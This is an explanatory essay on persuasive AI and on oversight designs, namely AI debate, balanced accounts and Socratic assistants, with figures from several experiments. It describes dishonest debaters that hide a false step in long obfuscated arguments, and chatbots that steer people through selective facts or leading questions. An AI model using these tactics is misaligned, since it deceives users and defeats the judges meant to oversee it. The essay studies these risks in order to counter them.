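Imagine a human advocate who can find a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the resident starts at 50%, hearing a convincing case should move her to

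0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) ≈ 67%.

Now imagine an AI that can find a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It is better than the human at arguing for either side, but hearing a convincing case from it should move her only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The table adds an AI that argues for true claims just as well but rarely makes a convincing case for a false one. The last column shows how often she would be right if she believed every claim that convinced her and rejected the rest, assuming half the claims are true.

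| Persuader | Convinces her of true claims | Convinces her of false claims | Her belief after a convincing case | Her belief after an unconvincing case | How often she would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advocate | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% | 65% |
| AI that argues well for anything | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% | 52.5% |
| AI that argues well only for the truth | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |

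The AI that can argue for anything leaves the listener barely better off than tossing a coin. She learns more when it fails to convince her than when it succeeds, because a failure should lower her belief in the claim to 33%. But it fails with only 7.5% of claims. She would need about 13 independent convincing cases from the AI to learn as much as from one by the human advocate.

The third row shows that persuasive skill isn't a problem when it comes with a large truth advantage. Real systems don't yet look like the second row. Jones and colleagues compared AI with human advisers. At the success rates they measured, being persuaded should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 55% if the adviser is the AI and to 66% if it is a human, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

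A rational listener should therefore almost ignore the AI in the second row. This protects her from 90 of every 100 false claims, which it could make convincing. But she also misses 95 of every 100 true claims, because she can't tell from how convincing a claim is whether it is true. If she doesn't notice the difference between the advocates and treats the AI's case like the human's, she will be 67% sure when she should be 51% sure.

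### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked "the basic skill of believing arguments", meaning that they didn't accept a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks most people are wise not to have this skill.

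As a young man, Scott Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him completely convincing. He then read the rebuttals and found them convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks made equally impressive cases for theories that couldn't all be true. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history, and decided to stop trying and accept what professional archaeologists believe. He points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning, since if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true.

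Alexander acknowledges that refusing to be persuaded by arguments has a drawback. People who take arguments seriously are more likely to fall for homeopathy or join a violent movement, but they are also the ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong, so he is glad that some people never learn to refuse.

He risks fairly little with his own version of this policy, because archaeologists know more about the Bronze Age than he does and he can find out what most of them think. The resident has no such consensus to consult on whether the charge is fair. If she ignores every argument she can't answer, she protects her mistaken beliefs as much as her correct ones. She keeps whatever opinion she already had, even if it came from a neighbour's complaint about parking.

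She could also apply it selectively. When the AI argues for the charge she supports, she could easily forget that it can argue for anything.

### Undercutting defeat

Philosophers call a reason to give up a belief a defeater. The usual example of an undercutting defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock. Someone believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object might still be red, but its looking red no longer supports the belief.

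*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, argues that persuasive AI could do this to beliefs that people form through argument. It defends the premises that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that technical problems in training make it plausible that such AI won't be reliably truthful. If both hold, learning that an argument came from such a system is like learning about the red light. Finding the argument compelling now gives the resident little reason to believe its conclusion, although she has no new reason to think that the charge is a bad idea. The paper also warns that such AI could make motivated reasoning worse.

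The paper calls this defeat pervasive because highly persuasive AI arguments would be common. The resident's neighbour may repeat a case that a chatbot gave him, and a newspaper column may have come from one. Suppose that half of the convincing arguments she could hear come from the human advocate in the table and half from the AI that can argue for anything, and that she can't tell them apart. Then the average success rates are 77.5% for true claims and 60% for false ones, and a convincing case moves her to

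0.775 / (0.775 + 0.60) ≈ 56%.

If she knew a human had made the argument, she would be at 67%. An honest advocate who never uses AI therefore loses more than half of his argument's force because other people use AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might become more stubborn and more sceptical of arguments in general if AI can argue for arbitrary views better than people can, which they describe as a social problem. Even if AI-written falsehoods never changed anyone's mind, they could spoil uses of AI that would otherwise help people to reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. Jones and Bergen think that either people may become stubbornly resistant to all persuasive arguments or valid arguments may win out.

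The argument in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* depends mostly on its second premise. If developers could build an AI like the one in the table's third row, and listeners had good reason to believe they had, its arguments would be far better evidence than a human advocate's. The harm arises because listeners don't know which kind of AI they are hearing. Truthful systems would be harmed too, since listeners who can't tell the systems apart will discount them all.

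### Checking the steps

An obvious reply is that the Bayesian calculation assumes the resident learns only that an argument convinced her, when she can also check each step of it. If the steps hold, it doesn't matter who wrote them or how many false claims the same AI could have defended.

The reply works for mathematics, because a clever persuader can't get a false theorem past a computer that checks every step of the proof. It also works for short arguments that rest on few facts. If the AI says that most of the poorest residents travel by bus and that the charge will pay for more buses, the resident can check both claims and then judge the conclusion.

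Checking works less well for longer cases. The people who checked the article about films caught only 52% of the misleading claims. Suppose that every case the AI makes for a false conclusion contains one misleading claim, that the resident catches it 52% of the time if she checks it, and that she never rejects a sound claim by mistake. If she checks every claim, the AI's success rate for false conclusions falls from 90% to about 43%, and a case that passes her check should raise her confidence in its conclusion from 50% to 69%. The AI's arguments are then about as informative as the unchecked human's. If there are 37 claims and she checks five at random, she has only a 7% chance of catching the misleading one, and a case that passes should raise her confidence to only 53%.

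Those figures also assume that the flaw is in a claim. If the AI has picked ten favourable findings out of a hundred, every step will pass, and she is back at 51% however carefully she checks. Checking can also fail when the AI knows how its listeners check, since it could choose the arguments most likely to get past them.

Arguments about right and wrong raise a further difficulty, because the resident has to judge many of the steps by whether they seem plausible. An argument with 20 steps, each of which she thinks is 95% likely to be true, has only a

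0.95^20 ≈ 36%

chance of having no false step, if the steps are independent. She could accept every step when she looks at it alone and still be right to doubt the whole. If the conclusion is that cleaners on night shifts deserve no exemption, and she is surer that this is wrong than that all 20 steps are right, she can reasonably reject it without being able to say which step failed.

This behaviour looked like obstinacy at the start, but here it is justified. That doesn't justify rejecting the parts of the argument she can verify. If she has looked at the timetable, she may accept that few night buses run and still refuse the AI's conclusion about the cleaners.

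## Two AI advocates, or one balanced account

If the resident suspects that some step in the case for the congestion charge is false but can't find it, she could have another AI look for it. If the charge's opponents also had a chatbot and the two argued in front of her, the opponents' chatbot would have good reason to mention the uneven data behind New York's early results, which she would never have thought to ask about. Or she could ask a single AI to set out both sides, which might also tell her what a lone advocate leaves out.

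### How the debate protocol works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has two AIs and a human judge:

1. Both AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
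4. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. That AI wins and the other loses, so neither gains by helping the other.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can settle herself, without comparing every destination or even every fact about these two.

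This can save a lot of checking. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't check a million numbers, but can require Alice to commit to a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. After about 20 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob cannot win.

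The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question. Brandolini's law seems to contradict this, but in a debate an AI does the refuting, and it needs to expose only one flaw. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for every point they leave unanswered, which is why the Gish gallop works. Under the 2018 rules, making 37 claims would give the opponent more chances to find a flaw.

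The resident might not have to watch any of this. Once developers have trained an AI by debate, it can answer questions directly, and they hope it will have learned to be honest because lying kept losing it debates. But that works only if the judges usually pick the right winner.

### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. The judge can question the AI but doesn't hear from an opponent. The resident's chat with the campaign's AI was much like this, except that she knew which side it was on.

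Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges to choose between two answers to questions about science fiction stories that only the AIs could read. The AIs could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Its 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant.

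Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

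The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Khan and colleagues' "before" figure comes from judges who answered without any help.

| Experiment | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60 | 88 | 60 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. The story questions suited debate unusually well, because the judges had no opinions to give up and could rely on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without those quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. The length of a debate may matter too, since *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in earlier experiments with the same kind of questions, debates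 of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy.

Carro and colleagues' result is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. People who read a debate were right only 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also started ten points below the consultancy group. The final gap of nine points, between groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that people correct themselves after a debate than that debate beats a single advocate on these topics.

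The effect of adding an opponent is clearer in the COVID-19 experiment. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. The sceptics' accuracy rose under both set-ups, and the difference between the two set-ups could be chance. Judges were overconfident in both, but less so after a debate.

Khan and colleagues also made their AIs more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. When both debaters were equally strong, more persuasive debaters led the judges to the truth more often, while more persuasive consultants led them to it less often. These tests used AI judges and verified quotations, so the results may not carry over to people discussing traffic. If they do, great skill at arguing is dangerous mainly when only one side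 has it.

### When a single adviser does better

Debate protects people from a wrong adviser by also making them listen to the wrong side when the adviser is right. The figures from Rahman and colleagues show the price. After consultancy, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the AI argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, the expected accuracy of someone who hears only that adviser is therefore

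0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

When *p* is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people reached after a debate. Someone whose adviser was right 90% of the time would have reached 79%, and so would have done better without the opponent. The calculation is rough, because people who knew their adviser was so reliable would probably have followed it more often. But it suggests debate is suited to advisers whose reliability is unknown or poor, which includes a campaign's chatbot. People who ask a good general assistant an ordinary factual question may be better off with a direct answer.

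### AI judges

The resident might ask the assistant on her phone to judge the debate for her. Developers have a similar reason to use AI judges, since training can require far more debates than people have time to read. The 2018 paper suggested training models to predict human judges' verdicts.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models judged debates. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debate had more chance to mislead them than to teach them. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, and reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it the backgrounds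 and beliefs of human participants.

Several people may judge better than one. In the 2026 experiments, group votes that gave more weight to confident judges were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

### Arguments too long to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the protocol with human debaters, mostly on physics questions, and found a way for the dishonest side to avoid losing, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

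Suppose an AI defends the false claim that the charge won't hurt any shops with a 200-step argument, one step of which is wrong. Both AIs know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. If there is time to check only five steps, chosen at random, the chance that they include the bad one is 2.5%. The honest AI can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound 200-step argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

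In mathematics, someone can know a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. For example, tests can show that a huge number has smaller factors without finding any of them. A liar could claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports their answer, then does the same for the smaller claim, and so on. Eventually the debater has assumed many falsehoods that all sound reasonable, and can use them to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question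 they were studying.

They had more success against paltering, which leaves the opponent with no false claim to attack. To counter it, they let the opponent challenge the overall inference by asking which answer the claims together support. An AI that told the resident only about the 51% improvement in crossing times would then have to defend what that figure implied about the rest of the district.

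Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate to deal with long arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

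This puts the burden on the side with the long argument. If neither AI can find the flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the steps, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable. The estimator then wins with roughly as much computing power as the prover.

Some correct arguments also lose under this protocol. The proof requires an argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the verdict. The earlier 20-step argument had a 36% chance of being sound with each step 95% likely, but it would have a 54% chance at 97%, and nobody can judge traffic forecasts precisely enough to tell 95% from 97%. The protocol would therefore reject it even if every step were true. The protocol can accept an argument that rests on five independent pieces of evidence, any three of which would be enough, because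 that argument has a 99.9% chance of succeeding if each piece is 95% likely and still 99.1% at 90%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem in a July 2026 revision. The theorem is still a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that people can play or judge this version well. The resident could still use its rule and give less credit to an argument that would fail if any one step were wrong.

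### Who the debaters are, and who speaks last

The protocol assumes that the two AIs are about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that if one is too strong, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. They solve this in training by using two copies of one model. But in a real contest over a congestion charge, a well-funded campaign could buy a better model than a residents' group and give it better research, and a resident's judgment could then depend on which side had more money.

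Another problem arises when the same model argues both sides, because the copies share their mistakes, much as the guru's followers did, and neither would mention a study the model had never encountered. Both also come from the same company, so on a question that affects its business, such as AI regulation, the company's training might have weakened one side of the case. Milgrom and Roberts's result about interested parties depends on the parties having opposed interests, but two copies of one company's model may have only opposed instructions.

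Copies of the same model may not be equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), an earlier study by Carro's team, found that models argue better for positions they already hold. This helps when the model is right about a fact, but it would tilt a debate about whether the charge is fair towards whichever answer training happened to favour.

Models from different companies would share fewer blind spots but might differ more in skill. Running the debate twice, with the models switching sides, can help show whether skill is deciding the result. If the same model wins both times, the resident has learned which model argues better but little about the charge. If the same side wins both times, she has some evidence about the charge, though she has to read twice as much.

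Swapping also deals with speaking order. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because their earlier study suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Irving and colleagues also mention that in the board game Go, the second player customarily gets extra points to make up for moving later, although it isn't obvious how a human judge would do that for an argument.

They also suggest testing whether a debate has worked by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled the question. Scott Alexander's opinion swung this way as he read Velikovsky and his critics.

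### One account of both sides

A single balanced answer is quicker to read, and most people could get one today, though they may have to ask for it explicitly. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that on opinion topics, models tended to select arguments for the answer they had given and leave out opposing views, but the prompts had asked for a yes or a no.

An answer can also persuade without openly taking a side. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 2,004 people, found that summaries stressing either benefits or harms moved readers' opinions in the matching direction, and that they had more effect at the top of the results page than in the middle. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as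 one told to persuade. Giving an AI a neutral purpose therefore does little to protect listeners if it selects facts one-sidedly.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of balanced answers to political questions, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and had AI models answer real questions from Reddit. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. 7,434 people rated a selection of the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

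Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that both sides share equally. Suppose 80% of the charge's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of one answer, 66% and 64% approve of another, and 50% of each group approve of a third. The 66–64 answer is the most neutral by this definition, because both groups approve of it more than the 50–50 answer and the gap between them is smaller than for the 80–40 answer.

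The balanced answers came out as the most neutral more often than any other kind. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of them was also less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. An AI company could therefore offer balanced answers without losing much popularity.

Approval is a limited measure, though, since the participants rated whether an answer was fair and included their view, not whether they understood the issue better afterwards or could spot a missing fact. It can still expose an AI that gives each side the same number of words but chooses weak arguments for one, because people on that side would probably notice. The city could ask opponents of the charge to approve the paragraph that states their case before any resident reads it.

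Somebody also has to decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues searched hundreds of survey questions to find one for each issue that captured the main disagreement. For the charge, that question would probably be whether people support or oppose it. An answer with one paragraph for each side, or a debate between two AIs, would then leave out the resident who wants the charge with an exemption for night workers and the one who wants better buses first. Adding a paragraph for each position makes the answer longer, and Stray and colleagues note that including one group's view may lower another group's approval.

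### False balance

Giving both sides equal space misleads people when the evidence is lopsided. Science communicators call this false balance, and have long worried that presenting a settled question as a debate makes the public think experts disagree. In the earlier example, 40 findings supported the claim that a charge damages shops and 60 opposed it, which put the probability of the claim at about one in a million. An account that presented five findings from each side would leave the resident at 50%.

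Giving space in proportion doesn't solve the problem. Four findings in favour and six against produce odds of

2^4 / 2^6 = 1 / 4,

or a 20% chance that the claim is true, which is still far too high. She needs the totals, and some idea of how many of the findings repeat one another. Someone must therefore weigh the evidence before writing the account, and she has to trust that judgement.

Debate could in principle avoid false balance, because Irving and colleagues let the AIs choose their own answers. On a settled question, both should choose the same one, leaving nothing to debate. But the three experiments with human judges always assigned opposite answers, one right and one wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether AIs would agree when they should. They do show the danger of forcing a disagreement, since people were still wrong about 30% of the time after debates on COVID-19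 claims that experts had already settled.

Models seem to invent disagreement less readily than one might fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether they switch to a two-sided answer when a user is sceptical of established science, and found that this was not their main failure.

### Matching the design to the question

Debate suits factual disputes in which the listener can check the deciding evidence. Whether shops inside New York's zone lost trade is a good example. Each AI can cite sales figures, criticize the other's comparison, and narrow the argument to a source the resident can open.

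For settled factual questions, such as whether the moon landings happened, a single account of where the evidence points is better than a staged debate or two equal paragraphs. The account should still explain why some people disagree and how experts answer them, so that a listener who later hears the other side's best point has a reply to it.

A balanced account is better suited than a debate to questions of value. No fact settles whether cleaner air is worth the cost to commuters, so a debater can argue for the wrong answer without telling a lie that the opponent could expose, and the better speaker would probably win. A page that states each position in words its supporters accept lets the resident compare them at her own pace.

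Forecasts are harder because nobody knows how far traffic would fall in the resident's own city, and two confident AIs could make the question look more answerable than it is. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission, since an AI that could win by claiming ignorance about everything would be useless. A balanced account could give a range and explain what it depends on.

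The charge raises all of these questions. The resident could have two AIs debate what happened to shops in New York, ask for an estimated range for traffic in her own city, and read a balanced page on fairness. If the AIs still disagreed over one sales figure at the end of the debate, she could look it up herself.

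## Assistants that question instead of arguing

A debate or a balanced account shows the resident both sides, but someone else still makes the arguments. A Socratic assistant is an AI that asks questions and structures the user's own reasoning instead of arguing for a conclusion. If she used one to settle her view of the congestion charge, the reasons would be her own, and it might seem that an AI that doesn't argue can't out-argue her.

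### How the conversation runs

The assistant first asks what she thinks and why. It then asks what evidence she has, raises a case against whatever she now believes, and leaves the conclusion to her. The table compares this conversation to one with the campaign's chatbot.

| Stage | Campaign's chatbot | Socratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the chat | Says that it will argue for the charge and cites the 11% fall in New York's traffic | Asks where she stands and what her main reason is |
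| She says the charge will ruin the shops | Cites New York's sales tax receipts | Asks why she thinks so, and what she would expect sales to do if she were right |
| She expects sales to fall within a year | Explains why New York's shops did well | Gives her New York's figures, says the data are early and uneven, and asks whether they change her mind |
| She starts to favour the charge | Moves on to cleaner air | Asks what she would say to a cleaner who drives home at 3 a.m. |
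| The chat ends | Asks for her support | Asks her to sum up her view and say what would change it |

Both AIs give her New York's sales figures, but the assistant waits until she has made a prediction, so she can compare the figures with what she expected. She also gets to think first, a chance Claire lost when her father arrived with his income statistics, and she has only a few claims to check instead of 37.

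### Lara and Deckers' proposal

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed an AI that helps people make moral decisions by asking them questions. They were responding partly to proposals for an AI adviser that takes a user's values and recommends what to do. A user of that adviser needn't understand how her values lead to its advice, so if it stopped working she might decide no better than before. Lara and Deckers also think she would rarely question her values if a reliable machine seemed to confirm them.

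In their design, the user has the first and the last word, and the assistant starts with no preset values. It has six jobs. For the resident, they might look like this:

- **Facts:** tell her if her judgement rests on a false belief, such as that the poorest residents mostly drive.
- **Concepts:** ask what she means by "fair".
- **Logic:** show her where her argument breaks down or conflicts with a principle she has used elsewhere.
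- **Plausibility:** tell her what the main ethical theories imply, and point out if her view is far from common sense.
- **Personal limits:** warn her if she is too tired or hungry to think well.
- **Action:** help her to carry out her decision, for example by writing to the council.

Few of these jobs consist only of asking questions. The assistant has to know the facts, judge the listener's logic and decide what counts as common sense, so the gap in knowledge between them remains. Lara and Deckers would even have the assistant require her to revise a judgement that has no factual basis. That is reasonable when the facts are settled, but it is close to arguing.

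A later version of the assistant, proposed in Lara's (2021) *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, would also help the user imagine how other people think and feel. Virtual reality might let the resident experience the cleaner's journey home. But somebody has to choose between the cleaner's journey and that of a child with asthma, and that choice could influence her more than any argument.

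### Whether questions improve reasoning

The best-known experiment on this, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some had an AI that explained its verdict, and some had an AI that turned the same kind of information into a question. Suppose a statement claimed that a charge will fail everywhere because it failed in one city. An explanation would say that one case can't establish a general rule, while a question might ask whether failure in one city means the charge will fail in every city.

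In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations, even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct. They also wanted to check other sources more often, which could help the resident, who checked nothing after talking to the campaign's chatbot. However, people who simply became more suspicious of everything would also catch more flawed statements. The task also suited questions, because people can find a logical flaw by thinking harder about a statement, but they can't work out New York's sales figures that way.

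An AI may not need to withhold its answer to make people think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 people. The usual kind justified the AI's choice. The other kind predicted what the person would probably choose and explained why the AI's choice differed. It left people better at making decisions on their own, and their decisions were no less accurate. Engaging with the person's own reasoning may therefore be what helps, and asking questions is only one way to do that.

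### Making the case oneself

If the resident has to produce the arguments herself, she might change her mind less than if an AI supplied them, or she might change it more deeply. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues studied this with 527 American Democrats and Republicans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026). 469 of them argued with GPT-5.1 about an issue such as voting by mail, and the rest wrote essays alone.

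The researchers randomly assigned each person to argue for or against their own opinion, and the AI took the other side. People who argued against their opinion had to make the opposing case themselves instead of hearing it from the AI. The AI either tried to win a debate or held a friendlier discussion in which it looked for common ground.

People who heard the opposing case from the AI moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards it than people who had to make that case themselves. The gap between their opinions of their own side and of their opponents also shrank more, by 0.21. Discussion worked no better than debate for people defending their own opinion, but for people arguing against their own opinion, it narrowed the gap between the two sides' ratings more than debate did (0.26).

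Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own opinion had become slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The AI argued in every conversation, so the study doesn't test a Socratic assistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing an eloquent AI defend people's real opinions discouraged them from reconsidering, which a Socratic assistant would avoid.

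The experiments by Argyle and colleagues come closer. Besides the generic and tailored messages, they tested two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In one, the AI argued directly against the person's view. In the other, it conducted a motivational interview, a method therapists use to draw out people's own reasons for changing. Its instructions were to use questions and reflections to help people convince themselves of an assigned position, without introducing new arguments.

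The researchers expected the interview to persuade people most, but it was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Arguing directly in conversation worked about as well as sending a single message. *Just the Facts* reports a similar result for conspiracy theories, where the facts accounted for most of the persuasion and one tailored message was about as effective as a whole dialogue. An AI that only asks questions apparently loses most of its persuasive advantage.

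Argyle and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, however, and the full effect of self-persuasion may appear later. Research reviewed by Zhu and colleagues suggests that people's own arguments change their attitudes more durably than other people's arguments do. This advantage shrinks when people struggle to think of arguments. A skilled assistant could make that easy by asking the right questions, and a campaign could use this technique as easily as a teacher could.

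### Questions that lead

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy guesses wrongly twice. Socrates then draws the diagonals himself and asks a series of simple questions, most of which the boy answers with a yes, until he agrees that the new square's side should be a diagonal of the original. Socrates says that he has taught the boy nothing and only asked questions.

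The boy in the *Meno* would probably not have found the diagonal without Socrates. But once he sees the drawing, he can count the triangles and confirm the answer, whoever led him to it. The resident can't check her conclusion this way if a series of questions leads her to decide that the charge is fair. Lara acknowledges that Socrates relies on a doctrine of his own in the dialogue, and wants an assistant that has none.

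A question can also imply a claim. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Immediately afterwards, people questioned by a generative chatbot had formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group. The campaign's chatbot could ask the resident what she will do with the time the charge saves her. That question assumes she will save time, but software that counts fact-checkable claims might not count it. A limit on claims would therefore do little to restrain a chatbot that persuades by asking questions.

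Questions that assume nothing false can still mislead by directing attention. Suppose that the resident could eventually think of six reasons for the charge and six against, all equally strong, and that each one doubles or halves the odds she gives to its being a good idea. All 12 would leave her at 50%. If the assistant's questions bring to mind five reasons for it and two against, her odds become

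2^5 / 2^2 = 8,

or 8 to 1, and she is 89% sure. This is the same problem as the ten findings chosen from a hundred, but harder to notice, because she thought of every reason herself. If she later discovers what happened, the assistant can truthfully say that it never told her what to think.

Persuasive AI already uses questions in this way. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined an AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories soon after the events they concerned. When it discussed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, about which little was yet known, it relied less on rational persuasion than it did with older theories and more on open-ended questions and appeals to caution. The questions served a good cause, but the AI already had a conclusion when it asked them.

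An auditor might struggle to detect an assistant that steers people with leading questions. When Argyle and colleagues mapped the wording of their AI's messages, the motivational interviews that pushed people in a liberal direction looked much like those that pushed them in a conservative one. The direction was clearer when another model summarised the argument in a sentence, so an auditor would need to look at which view the questions lead towards as well as how they are phrased.

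Lara thinks it is feasible to build an assistant that doesn't steer users toward any view, if it applies only rules of good reasoning, such as consistency and accuracy. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects to this proposal because the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". It recommends several AI mentors, perhaps modelled on Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, that openly disagree with one another and with the user. The resident would then know which view lay behind each question, but she would have to deal with several skilled mentors at once. Defenders of this approach accept that it makes moral thinking harder, and regard that as the proper job of philosophy.

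A city could also test a single assistant by having people pose as residents on either side. If the assistant asks opponents of the charge for evidence but accepts supporters' reasons without comment, it is steering people towards the charge. Both sides could also read its main questions in advance and say what was missing. Counting how many people end up in favour would be a poorer test, since people might come to support the charge because the reasons for it are better.

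### When an answer would be better

Answering questions takes effort. The conversations in Zhu and colleagues' study lasted a median of 16 minutes, and participants rated the mental effort at about 7 out of 9. They earned $24 an hour, yet the researchers discarded 27% of completed first sessions for poor quality. Few residents would do this unpaid for every local policy. Lara expects willing users to be mostly people who already share Socrates's belief that an unexamined life isn't worth living, and they may need the assistant least.

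People who know a subject well may also see little point in being questioned. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that displayed questions beside its predictions about treatments for back pain. One question was whether it mattered that a patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. The specialists generally thought such questions wouldn't help them much, because they either already considered these factors or thought them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or as help for novices.

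Six interviews about a prototype can't establish what most people want, but the specialists' criticisms are useful. They wanted questions that fitted the case, came at the right time, weren't too demanding and raised something they didn't routinely consider. They also wanted to be able to answer the questions and act on them. Asking the resident to estimate next year's traffic fails at least one of these conditions. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions to reduce over-reliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users.

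Sometimes the assistant already has the answer. If the resident asks whether traffic in New York fell, it should give her the transit authority's figure. If it instead asks what she thinks, and she leaves believing that traffic rose, the campaign's chatbot would have served her better. And if it withholds the figure to keep her from misreading it, it treats her much as Anna treated Bob when she hid facts about fetal development.

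Teachers often withhold answers, and pupils accept this because they have come to learn. Lara would allow the assistant to leave a user's inaccuracy uncorrected and follow the argument to its end, if this taught the user to be more precise. That suits a user who has signed up for a lesson in reasoning, but it suits her much less if she is deciding how to vote tomorrow and doesn't know that the assistant has noticed her mistake.

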